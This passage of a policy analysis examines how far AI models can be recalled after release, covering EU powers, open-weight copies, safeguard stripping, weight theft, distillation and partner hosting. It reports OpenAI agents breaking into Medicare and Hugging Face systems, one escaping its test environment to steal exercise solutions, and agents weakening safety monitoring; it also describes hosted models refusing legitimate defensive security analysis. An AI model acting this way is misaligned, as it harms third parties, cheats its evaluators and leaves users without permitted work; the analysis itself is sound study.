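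These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, but the Commission plans to use them slowly. It calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for when those discussions fail. The law allows it to move faster, because the formal dialogue before a request is optional. Staffing may be the tighter limit. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. A small team would struggle to assess a disputed jailbreak over a weekend.

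If a provider offers to fix the problem during the formal dialogue, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's agreement with Lutnick was similar in substance, but the government kept the power to reimpose the controls whenever it judged that circumstances had changed.

National authorities in EU countries have a separate power over high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, an authority can restrict such a product or take it off the market if the provider lacks the required paperwork or registration and does not fix this in time. This could remove a recruitment tool built on Claude while leaving Claude itself available.

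A European order would probably be easier to carry out precisely than the American one was. It would apply to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking users there, and AI companies already block whole countries. Some Europeans would get round the block with a VPN, but the provider could keep the model running elsewhere.

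## What remains possible after weights are published

If the European Commission asked the developer of an open-weight model to recall it, the developer could not fully comply. It could delete its own download page and ask other websites to delete theirs, but it has no access to the computers of people who already have the file.

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could retrain the models for harmful purposes "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this release with the rollback of GPT-4o a few months earlier. When the paper was written, people were downloading the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, more than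 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could not have returned any of those users to an earlier version.

### Copies, updates and safeguards

A published model is an ordinary file. gpt-oss-120b takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end chip, while gpt-oss-20b needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Neither has to contact OpenAI to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, concludes that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model once its weights are public.

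Updates are optional for the same reason, so companies that have built products on the model keep its flaws until they install a corrected version.

Safeguards inside the weights are not permanent either, because anyone who holds the weights can keep training them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals by accident.

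Removing refusals from published models has become popular. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, all published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Removing safeguards used to require some knowledge of a model's internals. A tool released in late 2025 made it much easier, and monthly output rose from about 89 models to about 338. These counts are approximate because 10a Labs sorted the models with an AI classifier and did not check the results by hand.

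### New versions, optional filters and licences

The closest substitute for a rollback is publishing a corrected version and recommending it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows how long people may keep using the old one. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train it, says it put stronger safeguards into later versions, including filtered training data. Yet in the summer of 2024, Hugging Face recorded over 6 million downloads of version 1.5 in a month, more than for any other image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Downloads overstate the number of users, because servers often fetch the same file repeatedly, and many people had harmless reasons to stay with a familiar model. But a safety update is least likely to reach the people whose behaviour prompted it, because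 anyone who wanted abusive images had a reason to avoid the newer versions.

Patches to filters have a similar weakness. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. OpenAI tells companies using gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections of its hosted models. A business that runs gpt-oss on its own servers for customers can screen requests, keep logs and ban users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But if someone finds a new jailbreak, each business has to patch its own filter, and OpenAI may not know who these businesses are.

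People who run the weights themselves can leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues still think filters are worth releasing, because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on. These benefits are real but depend on the user wanting the filter or not knowing how to switch it off.

A developer can't ban users from a model once its weights are published, but it can forbid certain uses in the licence and sue a company that breaks the terms, provided it learns of the breach and a court can reach the company. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Licence terms also tend to get lost when people modify a model and upload the result under a new name. Someone who breaks the licence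 can keep using the same copy, without even having to find another account as a banned ChatGPT user would.

### Taking weights down

A developer can also remove its weights from the sites that distribute them. Microsoft tried this with VibeVoice-TTS, a model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. It published the model on August 25, 2025, and released the weights of a larger version the next day. Within about ten days, Microsoft found people using the model in ways it had not intended. It deleted the larger version's weights from Hugging Face and took down the code.

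In its first statement, preserved in a user's backup, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft said it had disabled the project's page until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It could hardly meet that condition while other people had the weights. In the statement now on the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company drops the condition and says only that it removed the code. Microsoft still links to the weights of the smaller version.

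The larger version is still available from other people. A user uploaded a complete copy to Hugging Face on September 4, at most a day before Microsoft deleted its own. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later collection of the models, includes the 17.6 gigabytes of weights from that copy and the code Microsoft removed. Microsoft had released everything under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it, and AEmotion Studio points out that this permission still holds. Microsoft had therefore probably given up both the legal right and the technical means to have the copies removed.

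Some of Microsoft's safeguards remain in the copies. According to AEmotion Studio, its version still adds an inaudible watermark and a spoken notice that AI generated the audio to every recording. These features help against careless users, but someone with the weights can try to remove them with further training.

A faster takedown might not have helped. In 2024 Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM 2 within hours of releasing it because the developers had skipped a test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the files and soon uploaded them elsewhere, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. OpenAI took five days to correct GPT-4o, but the correction reached every user because OpenAI hosts the model.

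Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most heavily used model to be taken down. Runway, which released it, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024, after researchers and journalists linked it to images of child sexual abuse. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Civitai, another sharing site, kept the model and hundreds of others derived from it. A copy identical to Runway's original file is back on Hugging Face, and ZXC172 says in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* that people are preserving it for reasons such as testing old models.

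Platforms can remove models without waiting for the developer, but people who have copies can upload them elsewhere. When Civitai deleted models made to imitate real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Moderators who searched for a celebrity's name would not have found them.

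Deleting an uncensored model leaves its repackaged copies in place. On average, other users repackage each original 2.4 times, usually to compress it enough for home computers. However, 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, so a platform could slow the spread more by acting on a few redistributors than by pursuing the more than a thousand people who make the originals. Even then, copies would remain. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but versions of its models are still in circulation.

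Takedowns may still be useful despite these cases. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may give up when the obvious link stops working. Nobody appears to have measured how many give up.

### Deciding before release

Few safety measures work after a model's weights are published, so the main safety decision comes before publication. A developer can delay publishing the weights by releasing the model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, did this with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened it to more users and offered an API. It published the full weights only when its safety evaluations were complete.

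During the hosted stages, a developer can still correct the model and can cancel the final release if it finds something alarming. This is an improvement on the staged release of GPT-2, in which each stage put another set of weights beyond OpenAI's control. But a few months of hosting will not reveal everything people can do with the weights, especially after further training, which a hosted service may not allow.

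A developer therefore needs to test what an attacker could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained two versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, one in biology and chemistry and the other in hacking, and compared their abilities with the thresholds in its safety policy. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the level the policy calls "High", even though OpenAI had used some of the best training methods in the industry.

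This was a much better test than checking whether the published model refused harmful requests, because hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* OpenAI also reported that, on most of its tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the specially trained gpt-oss without that training. This matters if one judges a release by how much risk it adds.

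The test has two weaknesses. OpenAI ran it and judged the result itself, although outside experts advised it on the method. The result also covers only what attackers could do in August 2025. Training methods improve, and people can connect an old model to new tools. If gpt-oss turns out to be more dangerous than it looked, OpenAI cannot withdraw the published weights.

Tse and colleagues build this uncertainty into a framework for developers, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. It sorts models into three zones:

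- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards or retrain the model for harm. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer should restrict access, for example by hosting the model or admitting only vetted researchers, while it evaluates a wider release.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line the developer has set for unacceptable danger. The developer suspends the release.

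The same model can fall into different zones depending on how the developer releases it. A hosted model may be safe only because the company screens requests and bans abusers, and publishing the weights removes those protections. The framework therefore sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open weights than for hosted models. It also takes account of society's defences, such as whether DNA manufacturers check orders for dangerous sequences, so a model too risky to publish today might be acceptable later if those defences improve.

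This is a sensible way to make an irreversible decision, and notably, a company that publishes weights helped write the framework. Its weakness is that it relies on an overall judgement, with no formula for reaching one. Two developers could put the same model in different zones, and the more permissive decision would determine what everybody can download. If a developer learns after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework includes only measures that others can take, such as platforms and the organisations that might be attacked.

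### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Developers can also make a published model less useful to attackers by filtering dangerous material out of the text it first learns from. If the model never learns that material, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which is harder than undoing the model's training to refuse.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data in several steps, using less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. To keep computing needs that low, they let the filter discard many harmless documents too. The resulting models knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

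*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that an attacker could restore knowledge filtered out of a model's training data, but that this took up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. That is roughly the text of 2,000 books. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences that developers add later.

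| Defence | What it takes to defeat it |
|---|---|
| Separate filter released with the weights | Running the model without the filter |
| Training the model to refuse | A small number of harmful examples |
| "Unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training | In some cases, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples |
| Filtering the original training data | Up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens |

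The last row describes a modest expense, even though it is impressive beside the others. The protein study puts one full run of adversarial training at close to 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50. Even if a larger model cost a hundred times as much, a well-funded group could afford it. Assembling the right documents and knowing enough about the subject to tell whether the retrained model is correct are probably harder, so filtering offers more protection against a novice than against a laboratory.

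Filtering training data also doesn't remove information that users supply, so a filtered model may still be able to explain a dangerous document that someone gives it along with a question. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer can exclude a whole scientific field. They regard hacking as an open problem because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. A filter that kept Claude Fable 5 from learning to exploit software flaws might also have kept it from learning to fix them.

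How well filtering works depends heavily on the details of the filter. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, reusing its filters from GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. According to Casper and colleagues, this filtering was ineffective. One possible reason is that a model can still learn most of the same material from half of a large dataset. Limited general ability, more than the filter, seems to have kept gpt-oss below OpenAI's danger threshold.

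Research from the autumn of 2026 has not settled how much filtering training data can achieve. The protein study tested it on models that learn from protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was stronger in larger models. This is encouraging because it eases the concern that larger models would infer the missing knowledge. But the title of another paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), sums up an important objection, that a model may lack certain information and still be easy to retrain.

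Other researchers try to make the retraining itself difficult through tamper-resistant training, which aims to make removing a safeguard take almost as much work as training a new model. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards usually fail against the full range of changes an attacker can make, and that the tests researchers use can make a defence look more durable than it is. An attack that fails with one set of training choices may succeed with another, and an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. *DETER* (2026) moves this kind of defence into the model's original training, where filtering has worked better than later repairs.

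A more ambitious idea is to encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips that have received an authorised key. Developers could then stop issuing keys, which would restore something like revocability. No one has shown that this works for the most capable models. It would also make open weights less attractive, since users would again need the developer's permission.

### Default versions and large hosts

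Supporters of regulation object that arguments about irreversibility focus too much on the most determined attackers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people generally download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would not destroy every copy of a dangerous model, but it would make the model about as inconvenient for ordinary people and businesses to get as other illegal goods online. MacCarthy also thinks it is a mistake to leave out a safeguard just because someone could remove it.

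10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. The number of applications grew when the models became easy to install, not simply when more models were made. One registry of ready-to-run models appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications. If that registry stopped listing uncensored models by default, many developers would probably use whatever was easiest to install instead.

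Hosts also have more influence over larger models. gpt-oss-20b may run on a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need expensive servers and skilled staff, so most people who want to use one will go through a company that hosts it. That company can log requests and ban users much as the original developer could. Publishing the weights therefore moves these powers to many hosts rather than eliminating them.

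However, hosts may use their powers differently. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to it, so for some hosts the lack of safeguards is part of the product. A customer banned by one host can move to another, or rent bare servers and load the weights there. A cloud company that rents out bare servers may know who is paying but not what they are asking the model.

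Most users never alter a model's weights, but one skilled person can remove the safeguards and publish the stripped version for everyone else. Default safeguards still help a school that installs the official model, or a teenager who asks it something dangerous on impulse, though they do much less against someone who looks for a version without them. Nobody knows how many people fall into each group, because developers cannot see how people use the copies.

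## When a hosted model cannot be fully recalled

Hosting doesn't guarantee that a developer can recall a model. Someone may steal the weights, a competitor may train its own model on the hosted model's answers, or a business partner may run a copy on its own servers. Even switching off every copy doesn't undo what the model has already done.

### Stolen weights

If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can no more recall them than it could recall published weights. Theft may even be worse than publication in one respect, because a careful developer publishes weights only after testing what people could do with them once the safeguards are removed. A hosting company may instead be relying on classifiers, logs and bans, none of which protect a stolen copy. For example, anyone who stole Claude Fable 5's weights would in effect also have Mythos 5, without being vetted by Anthropic.

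Someone who steals a hosted model's weights will probably keep them private, because sharing them would alert the developer and help rivals. Theft may therefore add one dangerous user, while publication would add millions of users of every kind. After a theft, the developer keeps its controls over everyone else.

The usual benchmark for protecting weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They then defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

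| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the weights are a top priority |

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that leading developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres.

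Indirect evidence suggests that nobody has reached SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there, which would hardly be necessary if companies had already done it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what a data centre would need, is only in its first revision. But we can't tell from this evidence whether a given company is at SL2 or SL4, which are very different levels. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources, so a company may have to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same level.

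How much credit a hosted release deserves for being revocable therefore depends on who might misuse the model. A developer at SL3 can reasonably say that it could cut off an extortion gang, but not a foreign intelligence service, which may already have a copy of the weights. If a developer won't let an outside auditor confirm its security level, it seems fair to assume that a determined state could take the weights.

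Some thieves may not need a model's weights if they can get the techniques and design knowledge behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this knowledge, which is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer can give some of it away in a short conversation. A rival would still need chips and time to turn it into a model, but the original developer could not recall that model.

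### Abilities copied by distillation

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer questions, then trains a "student" model on the answers, which requires no break-in. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

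Once the researchers had collected their examples from o1, OpenAI could not have stopped them from training Qwen2.5-72B by banning them or withdrawing o1. Alibaba could not have stopped them either, because it had already published Qwen2.5-72B's weights. Distillation can thus move a skill from a hosted model into one that nobody can recall.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

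Bans and regional blocks evidently did not stop the traffic. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and software that switched routes when a provider blocked one. Some prompts had a model imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given, to extract reasoning the provider hides.

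The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne.

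Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor.

The claim about Fable 5 is the most contested. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already made it on July 22. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts complained of a lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on July 1 and Kimi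 K3 came out on July 15.

Xian left out the three days in June before Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Even with those days included, 17 or 18 days is far too short to build a model like K3 from scratch, though it may be long enough to collect answers for the last stage of training. The dates are therefore strong evidence against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable 5, but only weak evidence against Moonshot having used some of Fable 5's answers.

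The wider dispute is about how much distillation explains China's progress. The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

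Distillation is probably widespread. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, and that Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Both American companies have an interest in the matter, but the Chinese papers Reuters reviewed describe the practice openly.

The evidence about distillation's effect is much weaker. A billion tokens is roughly the text of 6,500 books, which is a lot of teaching material but tiny beside the trillions of tokens a large model first learns from. Distillation therefore more plausibly sharpens particular skills late in training than supplies most of what a model knows. But the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 well-chosen examples were worth using, so the amount of data is a poor guide to how useful it is. A proper test would train the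 same model with and without the American answers, and neither side has published one at the scale in dispute.

A distilled copy keeps selected skills of the original model and is often smaller and cheaper to run. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The copy also lacks the original's classifiers, logs and account checks, and it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer trains it to. If the original's developer later fixes a fault, the copy keeps whatever it learned from the faulty version.

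The student doesn't get the teacher's later improvements either, unless its developer collects new answers. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers worried that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

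The US agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. Only a company that hosts its model can do this. The altered answers might spoil a distiller's training set, while a ban would only stop it from growing. But The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know. This could hurt a programmer who relies on the answers more than a ban would, since a banned customer knows to look elsewhere.

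Hosting makes copying a model slower and less complete. A rival has to disguise its accounts, collect answers in bulk and train its own model, whereas it could download published weights directly. This advantage should shrink the longer a model is available, because rivals have more time to collect answers. It should also be smaller for skills that show fully in written answers, such as solving a programming problem step by step.

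### Copies on partners' servers

When a copy of the weights is on a partner's servers, the developer's control depends on who runs the model. If the developer rents machines from a cloud company but runs the model itself, it can stop the model much as it would on its own servers. If the cloud company runs the model as part of its own service, the developer may have to ask the company to stop it. The hardest case is a copy on a customer's private network, such as a government system with no internet connection. Someone may have to go there to switch it off, and the developer may have to take the customer's word that nobody made another copy.

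The kind of contract O'Brien and colleagues recommend can settle much of this in advance. It needs to state who may order a shutdown, how quickly the partner must comply, and whether the partner must delete the weights or only stop serving them. It should also cover smaller corrections, because an agreement to shut down a dangerous model does not necessarily require the partner to install a new classifier quickly. A developer can sue a partner that breaks these terms, but in most emergencies a lawsuit would be far too slow to help.

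Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 also reached customers who used the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was acting on a government order, and a partner might move more slowly if a developer wanted to withdraw a profitable model on its own judgement.

A small partner can account for most of a model's use after the developer decides to withdraw it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of requests go through servers the developer can stop in an hour, and 10% go through a partner that takes ten days. If people keep using the model at the same rate, about 96% of the requests made after the decision will go through the partner. Halving the developer's own response time would hardly reduce the total number of these requests.

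Each extra copy is also another that could be stolen. A hosted release should therefore get full credit for revocability only if the developer can show that it controls every copy, or that its partners have rehearsed a shutdown. An untested shutdown clause in a contract deserves some credit, but less than the ability to shut the model down directly.

### What a shutdown cannot undo

Some harm can continue after a hosted model is withdrawn. Someone who has read its instructions for making a poison still has them, and a program it wrote will run without it, as the surveillance software in Mali does. AI agents add another problem because they can change other people's computer systems directly.

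In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare site, run by the government agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

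| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 24 | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

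The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and when the Australian government announced the breach, it had found no sign of access to personal information. However, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that the agent may have reached three other government systems.

OpenAI had all the control that hosting can give. It had not released this agent, which ran inside the company without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any moment, but it didn't know about the breach. By the time it found out, switching off the model would not have removed the test file or closed the hole in the server. Only Services Australia could do that, and someone had to warn it first.

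OpenAI told Forlini that it had not notified the government earlier because it did not know about the breach until August. That explains up to 54 days of the delay but not the 29 or more that followed. The warning then went to a general address for security tips, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre learned of the breach only on September 15. Calling the centre on August 12 could have shortened the delay by a month without any new technology.

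Hosting did help OpenAI find the breach, because the company could go back over its records of billions of agent runs. Someone running an open-weight agent at home might have kept no records, and even with records might not have told the Australians about the breach.

In July, in a separate incident from the Medicare breach, another OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said the incident involved four accounts on four services. OpenAI blamed its failure to notice on poor monitoring and alarms, and says it has since strengthened both. In October, OpenAI also reported that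 some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

The power to withdraw a model is a weak safeguard for agents unless the developer can also detect trouble during a task. The Medicare agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m., so the developer would have had to detect and stop it within minutes. A developer can also limit the damage beforehand by restricting which outside systems an agent can reach, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone noticing in time.

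## What changeable models cost the people who rely on them

A company that builds a product on a hosted model has no say in when the model changes. The provider can retrain the model, tighten a filter or switch it off, often because of how someone else used it. An open-weight model will keep behaving the same way as long as somebody keeps the file and a machine to run it on. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the events of June 2026 had made businesses and governments hurry to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

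This objection to hosting applies even when the provider is careful and honest. The provider judges a change by its effect on everyone who uses the model, so it can be right to make a change that breaks a product one customer depends on.

### Changes without warning

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave an early demonstration in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started wrapping its code in extra formatting marks, which could stop an answer from running even when the code itself was correct. A person would have ignored the marks, but a company whose software ran the answers automatically would have had a broken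 product.

Customers were still complaining about such changes in 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) mentions a wave of complaints earlier that year from developers who said quiet changes to Claude Code had made it worse. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, some users reported that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more programming work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Complaints alone are weak evidence, because users are quick to suspect a decline when a model disappoints them, but in Fable 5's case Anthropic confirmed that some routine programming tasks would go to the less capable Opus 4.8.

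Small changes to a model do more damage when software calls it many times in a row. An agent that has to get ten steps right, and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, finishes about 90% of its tasks. If an update lowers the success rate to 97% per step, the agent finishes only about 74%. Someone chatting with the model would hardly notice a drop of two percentage points, and the provider's tests might miss it too.

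### Studies that nobody can repeat

Retirement is a bigger problem for researchers than for most businesses, because a newer model can't replace the one they studied. If a team reports that a model gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English, others need the same model to check the result, since testing its successor would only show how the successor behaves. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies.

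Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 versions of GPT-5 on December 10, 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on its forum. A scientific paper can easily take more than a year to get from experiment to publication, so a model used in the experiment may be retired before readers can check the result.

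Researchers can also lose a setting they rely on, even when the models stay available. Many set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that repeated runs give more similar results. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. Earlier versions still accept it, but not for Anthropic's more recent models.

Most retirements have little to do with safety. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. In an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI attributed a large batch of shutdowns in 2026 to reliability and simpler model selection. A provider could therefore keep old models open to researchers without giving up its power to withdraw a dangerous one. Anthropic already stores the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but so far it has made an exception only for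 Claude Opus 3.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

From July 9 to July 13, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym when the agent escaped its test environment. Hugging Face later reconstructed the intrusion and concluded that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

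Hugging Face did not know any of this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. It had logs of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use language models to work out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. Its staff first tried leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

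The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker data, and the credentials in the logs, inside the company. A stolen key may work until somebody replaces it, so sending such logs to an outside provider adds another place it can leak from.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the hosted models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacker did not face this obstacle. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which implies that the models under test were running without them.

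Hugging Face has an interest in open-weight models because its business is sharing them, and its disclosure does not include the refused requests or say how much time was lost to them. But the company also wrote that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, which makes its account more believable. It was also lucky in its timing. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June, and cites Business Insider's judgement that the model was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two months earlier, Hugging Face might have had to use a weaker model.

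Ng's team ran into the same problem when there was no emergency. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes asking Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of the team's own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model, so the team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng was promoting the project, but anyone can try to repeat the test, at least until the providers change their filters.

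### Restrictions on AI research

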